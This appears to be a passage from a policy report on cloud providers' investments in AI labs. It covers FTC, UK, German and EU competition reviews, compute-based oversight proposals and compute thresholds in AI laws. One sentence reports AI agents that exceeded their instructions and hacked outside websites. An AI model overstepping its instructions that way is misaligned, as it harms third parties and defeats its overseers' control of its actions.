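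Much of this is normal, since a company that builds data centres for a customer needs forecasts of what the customer will use, and an investor with billions of dollars at stake expects to see the accounts. The information also helps the provider as an investor. If a lab's growth slows, a provider that sees its revenue weekly can decide to stay out of the next funding round before other investors notice.

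The arrangement is more troubling because all three providers also develop models that compete with their partners'. One provider described its partnerships as a "bridge until our own model is competitive". At least one had access to the text its partner's models produced and planned to train its own models on it. A document also mentioned the risk of providers "cloning" their partners' research. At least one partnership let the companies place engineers in each other's teams, and one company called these engineers "the primary vehicle" for transferring technology.

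Providers also run marketplaces that sell many companies' models, where they can see which kinds are popular and learn about labs they have not invested in. Microsoft's catalogue had nearly 1,700 models in 2024.

FTC staff did not establish whether a lab's financial data reached the teams that built competing models. In a blog post published with the report, they listed this among the questions for further study, asking how providers share information between their AI, investment and cloud divisions. The potential harm to labs depends heavily on the answer, because a provider that shares the data internally can use a lab's sales figures to plan competing products. If a provider keeps its divisions apart, it is little different from any other well-informed investor.

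### One negotiation or two

At least one provider had said publicly that its investment in a lab and the lab's cloud commitment were separate because different teams had handled them. FTC staff found documents suggesting that more than one of the five companies saw the two as linked. One provider's list of strategic reasons for a partnership began with the opportunity for a large cloud commitment.

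Both accounts could be accurate, since two teams can negotiate two contracts that senior managers then judge as a single deal. A better test is whether the lab could have had the investment without the cloud contract. FTC staff could not tell, but they suspected that labs might have accepted longer commitments than they otherwise would have, because the commitments came packaged with money and computing.

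Tying investment to cloud purchases affects competition between cloud companies. If a lab must take the money and the computing together, a smaller cloud company that offers lower prices but can't invest billions will lose the contract.

### Two partial dissents

Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, Republican members of the commission, supported publication but dissented from the report's "Areas to Watch" section. That section covers access to computing and skilled staff, the cost of switching and the providers' access to sensitive information. They did not object to the description of the partnerships' terms, including circular spending, discounts and parity.

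Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions about the industry, or even about the partnerships themselves. Staff had acknowledged that analyzing the effects on competition was beyond the report's scope, so Ferguson thought the commission should not have published their speculation. He advised readers to skip that part or read it "with tremendous skepticism". But he also described AI as perhaps the greatest challenge yet to the dominance of the big technology companies, and urged the commission to make sure that those companies did not control AI labs to blunt the threat.

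Holyoak (2025) shared these concerns about the speculation in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*. She wrote that the report left no doubt that Google, Amazon and Microsoft play significant roles in shaping AI markets. She suggested that future work examine whether contracts between such companies contain terms that restrict free speech in consumer products.

Ferguson's objection is strongest against predictions, such as the idea that providers might cut off their partners' rivals. It is weaker against the passages on switching and information, which start from facts about the partnerships. Some chips need their maker's own software, contracts already bind a lab, and a provider receives weekly revenue figures. Staff speculated only about the consequences of these facts.

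### Findings that later contracts have overtaken

FTC staff concluded that the labs had to spend a large portion of each investment with the investor. Anthropic now owes Google about four times what Google invested, and Amazon six times what Amazon invested. OpenAI owes Microsoft 19 times what Microsoft invested. The investor's cash therefore covers only a small part of each lab's future bills.

Microsoft is no longer OpenAI's exclusive host. OpenAI must still offer new products first on Azure in most cases, which is closer to the parity terms in the staff report than to exclusivity.

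Technical switching costs have turned out to be manageable for a large lab. Anthropic can now move some of its work between chips from several makers. But contractual switching costs have grown. Anthropic's first commitment to Amazon lasted five years and averaged $800 million a year. Its current one runs until 2036 and averages about $11 billion a year.

The link between investment and cloud spending is also clearer in the newer contracts. However the teams negotiated in 2023, Amazon has since written the link into its contracts with both OpenAI and Anthropic.

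Staff reported that some of the companies had considered a full takeover of a lab by its cloud provider, while others were less receptive. A takeover of Anthropic now looks unlikely, because the offer price in its November 2026 listing valued it at more than $1 trillion and its founders control 50.1% of the votes.

The finding on information is the least affected. As a listed company, Anthropic must publish its results, so knowing its revenue gives its providers less of an advantage. They still see how customers use its models on their clouds and how much capacity it plans to use. Other investors can't see either.

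### The agency's later investigations

In November 2024, two months before the staff report came out, the FTC opened an antitrust investigation of Microsoft. The agency's demand for information ran to hundreds of pages and covered cloud computing, software licensing, cybersecurity and AI, according to Fortune (2024). The investigation continued after Ferguson became chair in 2025. He had backed a filing that January supporting Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

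*Trump's FTC moves ahead with broad Microsoft antitrust probe* (Nylen, Sisco and Bass, 2025) reported that about a third of the FTC's questions to Microsoft concerned AI. The agency wanted to know what Microsoft had spent on training models since 2016 and why it struggled to find enough computing power for its customers. It suspected that Microsoft had cut back its own AI research after investing in OpenAI, which would have removed a potential competitor. It was also examining whether Microsoft had structured the investment as a partnership to avoid a merger investigation, the complaint Slaughter had made about such deals when the study began.

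Holmes reported in *Microsoft’s AI Software Sales, OpenAI Deal Targeted by FTC Probe* that officials had asked Microsoft's rivals about its exclusive right to run OpenAI's models and its share of OpenAI's revenue. Microsoft gave up the exclusive right in April 2026 and accepted a cap on the revenue share, so a remedy aimed at those terms would now achieve little. But the new contract doesn't restore any research that Microsoft abandoned, so that part of the agency's concern remains.

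By early 2026 the investigation seemed to focus more on Microsoft's ordinary software business. According to Bloomberg's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026), the agency had sent demands to at least half a dozen of Microsoft's competitors. It was looking for evidence that Microsoft made Windows and Office harder to use on rival clouds, and it asked how Microsoft bundled AI with its other products.

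*Microsoft could be the next Big Tech antitrust target* (Feiner, 2026) described the demands later in the year, when the FTC had not filed a complaint. William Kovacic, a former FTC chair, told Feiner that agencies tend to gather this kind of information early in an investigation. The commission then had only two members, both Republicans, who could close the case with no commissioner from the other party to object or publicise the decision.

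The agency has publicly shown less interest in Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic. Its antitrust lawsuit against Amazon concerns retailing. In September 2026 it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, but over the dangers their technology may pose to consumers (Associated Press, *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers*, 2026). The companies had recently disclosed cases of AI agents that exceeded their instructions and hacked outside websites. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that the investigation also covered METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and that the agency would probably demand information from the companies within weeks.

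## Merger reviews in the UK, Germany and the European Union

While the FTC was collecting documents, competition authorities in Europe were deciding whether partnerships like these counted as mergers. The UK, German and EU authorities each examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. The UK also examined Microsoft's deal with the French lab Mistral, and Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic. None of these inquiries led to an in-depth merger investigation. British and German officials concluded that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI, but it had gained that influence when OpenAI had hardly any business in their countries.

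### What counts as a merger

Legislators wrote merger rules with takeovers in mind, where the authority asks whether the purchase will harm customers. In an in-kind compute deal, the investor usually gets only a minority stake, often without votes. But a lab that can't work without its investor's computers may give way to the investor on matters that a shareholder would normally need votes to decide.

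The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review some deals of this kind because the Enterprise Act 2002 covers more than ownership. The lowest level of control under the Act is material influence, the ability to affect another company's commercial policy, for example by vetoing its plans. Above that are de facto control, the ability to decide that policy without legal control, and a controlling interest, which is legal control. *Open and shut*, a commentary by the law firm Macfarlanes, explains that an investor moving up a level counts as a new merger.

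A deal must also be big enough in the UK for the CMA to review it. When the CMA examined these partnerships, the lab needed UK turnover of more than £70 million, or the two companies together had to supply at least 25% of some product or service in the UK, with the deal adding to that share. The CMA has four months to open an in-depth investigation, counted from the merger or from the day the important facts become public, whichever is later.

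### A test for dependence on compute

In its smallest case, which concerned Microsoft and Mistral, the CMA explained how it would treat compute contracts. Mistral had agreed to use Azure for part of its computing and to offer its main commercial models there. Microsoft put €15 million into bonds that would convert into less than 1% of Mistral's shares.

The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with Mistral AI* (2024) accepts that a compute contract can give a supplier material influence over a lab if the lab becomes so dependent that the supplier can shape its commercial policy. Exclusivity that locks the lab in, or terms that restrict how it sells its technology, would be evidence of this. Mistral's contract had neither effect. Mistral got a modest part of its contracted compute from Azure, had other cloud providers, and didn't need Microsoft's consent for its decisions. The CMA closed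 the case in May 2024.

An investor can meet this test without owning shares. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *UK CMA Provides First Insights into the Application of UK Merger Control*, the key question is whether the arrangement gives one company some means to influence the other's main commercial decisions, for example by making it economically dependent. MLex's *UK decision not to probe Microsoft-Mistral leaves more questions than answers* called the test so vague that it cast suspicion on almost any investment by a large technology company in an AI developer, which might discourage such investment. The test is vague about how much dependence is too much, but two of its factors are easy to check: how much of its compute the lab buys from the investor, and which decisions need the investor's consent.

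### Amazon and Google as Anthropic's investors

The CMA closed its case on Amazon and Anthropic in September 2024 without deciding whether Amazon had influence over Anthropic. Amazon had invested $4 billion through notes that could convert into non-voting shares, was Anthropic's primary cloud provider, and could advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues. The CMA closed the case because Anthropic's UK turnover was below £70 million and the CMA found no product or service of which the two companies together supplied at least 25% (*Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC*, 2024).

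The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade association, had argued for the same result. It told the CMA that the companies overlapped only in developing AI models, a field in which the CMA had counted more than 300 competitors (CCIA, 2024).

The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) found in November that Google had no material influence over Anthropic. Google had no votes or board seat, and other investors had the same or similar rights to be consulted. Anthropic bought compute from both Amazon and Google, sold its models through several channels and raised money from many investors. Contact between the two companies was frequent but mostly technical. The CMA added that a supplier could still have influence without exclusivity.

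Google's rights dated from a side letter first signed in October 2022. The CMA learned of them only in April 2024, while it was investigating Amazon.

An important reason the CMA cleared Google's partnership with Anthropic was that Anthropic also relied on Amazon, its primary provider. The CMA made no finding on Amazon, which had the stronger claim to influence over Anthropic.

### The UK inquiry into Microsoft and OpenAI

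The CMA invited comments on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI on 8 December 2023, according to its case page, *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023). OpenAI's board had fired Altman three weeks earlier, and the CMA suspected that Microsoft's part in his return showed a higher level of control over OpenAI.

Microsoft acknowledged during the inquiry that it had been able to influence OpenAI's policy since 2019. The admission had little effect because the deadline for reviewing the 2019 investment had passed. The CMA had not looked into that investment when Microsoft made it, since OpenAI was selling nothing in the UK. Microsoft briefed the CMA again in February 2023, just after its $10 billion investment, and the CMA considered that the influence was not new. The CMA could therefore act only if Microsoft had since gained de facto control.

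The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) concluded that Microsoft had not gained de facto control of OpenAI. It called Microsoft "an influential actor, rather than a driver" in Altman's return. It found that Altman might not have come back without Microsoft's support, but that OpenAI's employees and executives also played an important part.

The evidence on compute was stronger. The CMA found that Microsoft's control of OpenAI's compute supply gave it a means to exert significant pressure on OpenAI. Microsoft's conduct, which is redacted in the published text, had hampered OpenAI's sales and its work with partners on other clouds. OpenAI changed its account during the inquiry. It first denied that Microsoft had even material influence, but in September 2024 it described Microsoft's position over five critical inputs, in wording the CMA also redacted.

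The CMA also considered Microsoft's commercial rights. In early 2023 OpenAI approached Microsoft about working with a software company whose product competed with one of Microsoft's, and the collaboration did not go ahead. OpenAI did make a deal with Apple, which Microsoft seems to have been content with. OpenAI also found other investors, launched products aimed at Microsoft's corporate customers and added features for Google Drive. The CMA took this as evidence that Microsoft could influence OpenAI's policy but not determine it.

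The formal inquiry lasted one day, from 4 to 5 March 2025. TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* reported critics' suggestions that government pressure to prioritise economic growth had shaped the result. The inquiry's length is poor evidence for this, since the CMA had been gathering documents for almost 15 months. Joel Bamford, the CMA's director of mergers, said the decision concerned only jurisdiction, according to ITPro's *The CMA just dropped its probe into the Microsoft–OpenAI deal*. The CMA did not decide whether the partnership harmed competition.

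### Germany and the European Commission

Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, had already reached a similar conclusion about Microsoft and OpenAI. German law requires only "material competitive influence", and its *Cooperation between Microsoft and OpenAI currently not subject to merger control* dates Microsoft's influence to 2019, or 2021 at the latest. But companies must notify a deal under Germany's transaction-value rule only if the target has substantial activities in the country, and OpenAI had none until 2023. Microsoft already had its influence by then, and the Bundeskartellamt did not think the 2023 investment had increased it.

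It announced this on 15 November 2023, two days before Altman's dismissal, so it could not consider the events that prompted the British inquiry. It said it would have to look again if Microsoft's influence grew. It also noted that because the two companies were legally separate, their cooperation had to comply with ordinary competition law.

Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, can act against Microsoft without finding that a merger took place. Section 19a of the German Competition Act lets it intervene faster against companies of "paramount significance" across markets. In announcing Microsoft's status under Section 19a, the Bundeskartellamt (2024) cited the company's strength in cloud computing, which let it form partnerships with innovative suppliers such as OpenAI.

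EU merger rules are narrower because they require control. The European Commission (2024) said in January that it was checking whether they applied to Microsoft's investment. In June its competition commissioner, Margrethe Vestager, said they did not, because Microsoft had not acquired lasting control, according to PYMNTS. Vestager then turned to antitrust law, which covers abuse by dominant companies. ABC News' *European Union's competition boss signals fresh AI scrutiny for Microsoft-OpenAI deal* reported that the Commission wanted to know whether exclusivity clauses could hurt competitors. It asked Microsoft's rivals, according to Fortune's *EU to grill Microsoft rivals about OpenAI investment* (2024).

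| Deal | Authority and date | Finding on influence | Why there was no merger review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | Bundeskartellamt, November 2023 | Material competitive influence since 2019 or 2021 | Little German business at the time, no deeper link since |
| Microsoft and Mistral | CMA, May 2024 | None | No influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | European Commission, June 2024 | No lasting control | EU rules require control |
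| Amazon and Anthropic | CMA, September 2024 | Undecided | UK turnover and share of supply too small |
| Google and Anthropic | CMA, November 2024 | None | No influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | CMA, March 2025 | High degree of material influence since 2019 | Too late to review 2019, no rise to de facto control |

The timing problem in the OpenAI case could recur with any young lab. An investor usually gains influence while the lab is small and has few customers, when the deal falls below the review thresholds. By the time the lab is large enough to meet them, the investor already has influence, which can then grow a great deal without triggering a UK review unless it reaches de facto control.

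### Can a supplier influence a lab without votes?

The CMA's evidence suggests that a company supplying compute can influence an AI lab without the right to appoint a director. Microsoft's 2023 agreements gave it no such right at the OpenAI nonprofit, yet its control of compute affected what OpenAI could sell and to whom. Google's stake in Anthropic came without votes or comparable leverage and gave Google no such power. Compute may not explain the whole difference, because Microsoft also had a licence to OpenAI's technology and a veto over its restructuring.

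A provider can influence a lab through compute alone. Suppose a lab rents all its compute from one provider, which owns none of its shares. The lab could earn $500 million from a new product that competes with the provider's software. It fears that launching the product would raise the chance of a six-month delay to its next machines by 30 percentage points. The delay would cost it $2 billion in sales, so the expected loss is $600 million and the lab drops the product, even if the provider never makes a threat. If a second provider could cover half the shortfall, the expected loss would fall to $300 million and the lab would launch.

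In this example, the provider has power over the lab because it has discretion over deliveries and the lab lacks alternatives. A contract with fixed delivery dates and penalties would weaken that power. So would the provider's need for the lab's payments, which has grown as labs have come to account for more of their suppliers' sales.

The end of Microsoft's exclusive rights over new capacity probably affected the British decision, though it is impossible to say whether it changed the result. Microsoft replaced those rights with a right of first refusal on 21 January 2025, six weeks before the CMA closed the case. The CMA wrote that it had reached its view "particularly in light of recent developments" that made OpenAI less reliant on Microsoft. But the CMA also relied on OpenAI's new investors and independent business decisions, and Microsoft kept exclusive rights over the API. Because the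 CMA was judging the partnership "in its current form", it did not have to decide whether Microsoft had controlled OpenAI earlier, for example in 2023. Companies under investigation therefore have a reason to loosen their terms before the decision, which can benefit the lab even without a formal remedy.

### Would the deals of 2026 escape review?

The size tests would no longer keep deals by Anthropic's investors out of UK merger review. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 raised the UK's turnover threshold to £100 million in January 2025. That is about $126 million at the exchange rate the CMA used for Google's case, or 0.2% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. The Act also lets the CMA review a deal if one company has at least 33% of the UK supply of a product or service and UK turnover above £350 million, and the other has a link to the UK. Google would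 almost certainly meet the share and turnover conditions through its search engine, and the two companies' products would not need to overlap.

The outcome would therefore depend on influence. Amazon's and Google's stakes are capped and carry no votes, so influence through shareholder meetings is very unlikely. These restrictions do not limit influence through compute, distribution or finance, all of which the CMA examined in Google's case after noting that Google had no votes.

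On those points the evidence is mixed. Anthropic can move work between suppliers, holds far more cash than it owes them in the next year, and has founders who control the company. But it has also signed minimum spending commitments that run for up to a decade, and it earns almost half its revenue through the three providers' marketplaces. The CMA would probably find no material influence today, mainly because Anthropic has several suppliers. It could decide differently for a lab with the same caps and non-voting shares but only one cloud provider. EU rules require control, which the caps and lack of voting rights would probably rule out on their own.

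Timing would again be an obstacle, because the CMA is too late if Amazon gained influence with its first investment in 2023. If the influence came from a contract signed in 2026, the CMA could argue that the four months began when Anthropic published the terms on 26 October, which would give the CMA until late February 2027.

Microsoft's conversion of its profit claim into about 27% of OpenAI does not obviously create a new merger in the UK either. The CMA already accepts that Microsoft has material influence over OpenAI, so the new shares would create a new merger only if they gave Microsoft control. That is less likely than it was in 2023 because OpenAI is free to use other clouds.

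### What the UK has done since

The CMA could also address dependence on cloud providers through a market investigation, and it began one in October 2023. Unlike a merger review, a market investigation covers a whole industry and needs no change of ownership. The CMA found that Amazon and Microsoft had significant market power, and that fees for moving data out and poor compatibility between clouds made it hard for customers to switch, according to Slaughter and May's *CMA announces actions on business software and cloud services*.

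The final report of the CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* (2023) recommended in July 2025 that the CMA consider giving Microsoft and Amazon "strategic market status", which would allow it to impose rules of conduct on them. On 31 March 2026 the CMA's board instead accepted non-binding commitments from both companies on data fees and compatibility, according to Tech Policy Press' *UK cloud regulator opts for voluntary commitments, launches Microsoft investigation*. The CMA planned to investigate Microsoft's business software from May but left Amazon out, according to Computer Weekly's *CMA to launch strategic market status investigation into Microsoft*.

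The CMA attributed its change of course to steps the two companies had already taken, according to Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions*. Slaughter and May also mentioned the government's instruction to focus on growth. Lower data fees would do little to help a lab such as Anthropic, because it is tied to its providers mainly by minimum payments.

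The government also wants to limit the CMA's discretion over mergers. The Department for Business and Trade's *Refining Our Competition Regime* (2026), a consultation published on 20 January, proposes fixed lists of factors for deciding whether a deal meets the share-of-supply and material influence tests. The current lists are only illustrative, according to Linklaters' *Government proposes amends to UK competition regime*. Under the proposal, the CMA could assess share of supply using only measures already in the Act, such as value, quantity, capacity and number of workers, according to the law firm Wiggin.

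For compute deals, the wording of the material influence list matters most. If the list includes dependence on a supplier, the Mistral test will remain and be stated more clearly. If it covers only votes, board seats and similar rights, a lab could depend completely on one cloud provider and the CMA would have no power to review the deal. Osborne Clarke (2026) expected the fixed factors to narrow both tests. Solicitors Journal's *Merger reform signals procedural shift, not enforcement retreat* doubted that the CMA would become less willing to intervene where it had serious concerns, but the CMA cannot intervene in deals outside its jurisdiction.

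### The case for leaving the deals alone

The main argument against intervention is that cloud providers are funding competitors to their own models. Google, which develops Gemini, has invested at least $30 billion in Anthropic, which makes Claude. The Jersey Evening Post's *Competition regulator clears Amazon’s partnership with AI firm Anthropic* quotes an Amazon spokesperson as saying the company was "helping to spur entry and competition" in AI. Microsoft called investment and partnership essential to newcomers when the CMA cleared its Mistral deal, according to Fortune (2024). The CMA agreed that partnerships can give labs scarce computing and bring their models to market sooner.

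Later events mostly support this view. Anthropic has become a trillion-dollar company that sells Claude on all three big clouds, and OpenAI is now free of most of Microsoft's restrictions. If an authority had blocked Microsoft's first billion in 2019, OpenAI would have had few other sources for the money. The argument is weaker for recent rounds, which attracted many investors who don't sell computing.

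This argument supports allowing the investment, but it doesn't justify every term that comes with it. The CMA worried that Microsoft would keep OpenAI's models from rival clouds, and until April 2026 OpenAI's API was available only through OpenAI and Azure. The harm may have been modest, since the CMA had found that access to AI models was not yet a strong reason for customers to choose a cloud. Even so, an authority could have challenged that exclusivity under antitrust law without deciding who controlled OpenAI. The European Commission began asking about the exclusivity in June 2024, and Microsoft and OpenAI dropped it themselves 22 months later.

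## Compute rules and audits when the cloud provider owns part of the lab

Some plans for regulating AI safety depend on the same hold over labs that makes competition authorities worry about cloud providers. A provider knows who rents its machines, how many they rent and for how long, so a government could make it report customers that train very large models. Researchers developed a detailed version of this plan in 2024, and the US Commerce Department proposed a rule containing part of it. By then the largest providers had invested in the labs they might have to report on.

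### Why regulators look to compute

Anyone can copy data and algorithms, but compute needs physical machines. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) gave four reasons why this makes compute a good point of control: large data centres are hard to hide, suppliers can refuse to sell or rent out chips, officials can count the chips and their operations, and very few companies make the most advanced hardware. They also warned that badly designed controls could invade privacy, harm the economy and concentrate power.

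Larger training runs also tend to produce more capable models, and a lab knows the size of a run before it knows what the model can do. Several laws therefore use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. Computation is a count of single calculations, such as one multiplication:

Operations = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × time × share of peak speed achieved

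*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a training run of 10^26 operations would take about 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 days at 34% of their peak speed. A cloud provider's billing records already show how many chips a customer used and for how long. The share of peak speed is harder to know, but a provider can assume a figure or estimate it from power use and network traffic. Even without that figure, the records set an upper limit on the size of any training run the customer could have done.

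### Cloud providers as checkpoints

Heim and colleagues proposed that cloud providers help regulate AI the way banks help prevent money laundering. Providers would secure the machines, keep records of who used them, verify what customers say about their work, and cut off customers that break the rules.

In one example, a provider first lists which of its groups of machines could train a leading model. It checks the identity of anyone who wants to rent one and asks what they will use it for. Software compares that answer with the customer's actual usage. Training is recognizable because it keeps thousands of chips busy at a steady rate and sends little data to the outside world. Staff investigate unclear cases. The provider could also withhold the machines until the customer shows it has notified the government.

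Interviews with six providers suggested that many already collect the necessary data in running their services. In one study, software recognised AI workloads with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. But academics had run most of the test workloads, on few kinds of hardware, and a 5% error rate would be high if each error could lead to a false report to a regulator.

Cloud providers could confirm the size of a training run much more easily than its safety. They can't tell which data a lab used, or whether it ran a particular safety test, without looking at the lab's code and data. So the plan would give regulators an independent check on whether a rule applies to a lab, but only a little evidence of whether the lab followed it.

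### The customer-identification rule of 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that handles export controls, published a proposal titled *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* in January 2024. It covered American providers of infrastructure as a service, meaning raw computing that customers rent over the internet. These providers would have had to verify the identity of all their foreign customers, make foreign resellers do the same, and report any foreign customer whose purchase could let it train a large AI model with potential uses in cyberattacks.

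Donald Trump's Executive Order 13984 of January 2021 called for customer identification, and Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 added the reports on AI training. Biden's order also required American labs to report their own large runs, but gave cloud providers no part in checking those reports.

Cloud providers knew little about many of their customers. When the Commerce Department first asked for comments in 2021, respondents said that providers did not collect a uniform set of information and normally required an email address and a payment method. Some respondents doubted that identity checks would stop skilled attackers.

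Industry also objected to the 2024 version. The think tank ITIF argued in *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the government had not publicly shown why it needed the rule, and that the rule could undermine foreign customers' trust in American clouds. The trade association i2Coalition asked in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) that providers be allowed to rely on customers' own certifications about their AI models. That would have saved work but removed most of the value of a checkpoint, because the government would have received the lab's own account through a different company.

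The Commerce Department appears never to have issued a final version of the rule. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* as proposed, not enacted. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports. A March 2026 presidential notice on govinfo, the government's document site, still lists the 2021 order among the measures against cyberattacks, so the department could in principle finish the customer-identification half of the rule. That half matters less for AI labs, since Amazon, for example, already knows who Anthropic is.

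Even the full rule would not have applied to the main in-kind compute deals, because it covered only foreign customers. Microsoft might have had to report on Mistral, but not on OpenAI.

The department took a different approach in November 2026, when BIS (2026) issued a rule to stop companies in restricted countries from renting advanced chips that they may not import. Since 2009 BIS had treated cloud computing as outside export controls, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides significant compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", summed across linked data centres, according to Morrison Foerster's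 *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026). That is roughly 750 H100s, about an eightieth of the number needed for a run of 10^26 operations.

To comply with the BIS rule, cloud providers will have to know more about their customers. The rule depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so a cloud provider's minority stake in an American lab makes no difference. The rule took effect on 19 November, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

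### What part-ownership changes

A provider that owns part of a lab is better able to check how the lab uses compute. FTC staff found that providers could see some labs' revenue and future computing needs. This information would help them notice a training run that didn't match a lab's declared plans. Where the provider also designs the chips, as Google and Amazon do for Anthropic, it is also better able to tell what the machines are doing.

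A cloud provider that owns part of a lab also has more to lose by reporting it than a provider with no stake. Heim and colleagues wrote that close partners have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting", because both profit from rapid progress. The sums at stake have since grown. At the offer price, Amazon's 1.94 billion Anthropic shares were worth about $161 billion. If Amazon had a duty to report a serious violation, and doing so would lower the share price by 1%, it would lose about $1.6 billion. If it expected a one in ten chance that regulators would discover its silence, a fine would have to exceed about $16 billion to outweigh that loss. Under California's SB 53, the maximum fine for an AI developer is $1 million per violation.

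This calculation leaves out several reasons for Amazon to be honest. A cover-up would damage its shares and its reputation with other customers, and many employees would have to know about it. Falsified billing records could also make Amazon's audited accounts inaccurate. A shareholder also has an interest in the lab's safety, since a disaster could make its shares in the lab worthless. But the shareholder can lose only its investment, and the public would bear the rest of the damage.

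Competing with the labs also gives the providers a reason to report too much. Suppose a false alarm delays a lab's next model and cuts the lab's value by $20 billion. A provider with a 15% stake loses $3 billion. If its own models win business worth $4 billion during the delay, it gains $1 billion overall. If they win only $1 billion, it loses overall and would rather not report. A regulator can't easily tell which case applies, so it can't simply correct for a known bias.

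A cloud provider that cut off Anthropic because of a mistaken suspicion might be in serious breach of contract, which could release Anthropic from a commitment worth more than $100 billion. No provider would take that risk without legal protection, but a provider with such protection could use it to cut off a competitor. Heim and colleagues therefore called for formal rules on when a developer may lose access.

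### A lab with several hosts

When a lab rents from several clouds, no single provider has a complete record. For example, a lab might use 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model on one provider's chips, then 5 × 10^25 on another's for reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model improves by trial and error. The total of 1.3 × 10^26 is above California's threshold of 10^26, which includes later training, but each provider's share is below it. The lab may have split the work only because a different kind of chip suited each stage.

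Heim and colleagues were mainly concerned with deliberate splitting, which resembles breaking a bank transfer into small sums to avoid a report. They thought it would be difficult because each generation of models usually takes about ten times as much compute as the last. If regulators set the threshold just above today's models, a lab training the next generation would need more than ten providers to keep each one's share below it. That reasoning holds for a run of 10^27 operations but not for the run in the example, which is only a little over the threshold.

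They also suggested that providers measure the rate of computation as well as the total. Completing 10^26 operations in 90 days requires about 1.3 × 10^19 operations per second. If the lab in the example did its first stage in 60 days, it would exceed that rate and the first provider would notice, but the second provider would see nothing unusual if its stage took 90 days. A large lab also uses a lot of compute to serve customers, so a rate test would flag it constantly unless the provider could tell training from inference.

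Another proposal is for providers to exchange information about customers' training runs in a form that protects confidential details. Amazon, Google and Microsoft would then be sharing data about Anthropic, which all three partly own and compete with. Heim and colleagues noted the antitrust risk. It would be safer for each provider to send its figures to the regulator, which could add them up without telling one provider what the lab does with another.

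### Computation, revenue and cost

The laws now in force mostly rely on labs to report on themselves, and they use different measures to decide which labs have duties. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the developer must notify the European Commission. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It adds duties for developers whose annual revenue, including affiliates' revenue, exceeds $500 million.

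An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, with cost calculated from average market prices for cloud compute when training began. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because it focused on the largest and most expensive models.

| Rule | Measure | Effect of discounts or credits |
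|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations | None |
| SB 53, all covered developers | More than 10^26 operations | None |
| SB 53, large developers | Also more than $500 million of annual revenue | Indirect |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million at market prices | Small, if the lab assesses market prices fairly |

In-kind pricing affects cost most. In a hypothetical case, a lab trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The compute would cost $150 million at list price, but the cloud provider, which owns part of the lab, charges $80 million. If the lab pays entirely with credits, it spends no cash.

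| Price used for the same run | Cost ($ million) | Above $100 million? |
|---|---|---|
| List price | 150 | Yes |
| Market price, if 80% of list | 120 | Yes |
| Market price, if 60% of list | 90 | No |
| Partner's price | 80 | No |
| Cash paid under credits | 0 | No |

A cost rule based on list price would cover this run, but one based on what the lab paid would exempt it. An independent lab that paid $120 million for the same computation would then have legal duties that the provider's partner would not. SB 1047 avoided this by ignoring the lab's own price. It still left room for dispute, because the developer would have assessed the cost and most large contracts are private. Assessing the compute at 60% of list price instead of 80% would put the run outside the rule.

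Market prices also change. If the run cost $90 million at October 2025 H100 rental prices, it would have cost about $124 million at March 2026 prices, so a lab that started training in March would have had duties it could have avoided by starting in October.

The cost test would rarely have mattered for runs on H100s. Running the 60,000 chips that Heim and colleagues described for 90 days would use about 130 million chip-hours, or about $305 million at the March price of $2.35 an hour. The test would exempt a lab only once newer chips had made 10^26 operations much cheaper, as in the hypothetical example. Cost rules therefore become more vulnerable to in-kind pricing as hardware improves.

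Discounts don't change a lab's revenue, but in-kind deals can still weaken a revenue test, because a lab backed by a rich cloud provider can train a very large model before it has customers. OpenAI did much the same with GPT-3. Under SB 53, such a lab would have to publish a basic report on each new model above the compute threshold, but it would not have the duties of a large developer, including publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

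The investor's revenue could close this gap if the investor were an affiliate, which SB 53 defines by control. Amazon does not control Anthropic, so Amazon's revenue does not count towards Anthropic's. As in merger reviews, a provider can have a lot of influence over a lab without meeting the legal test.

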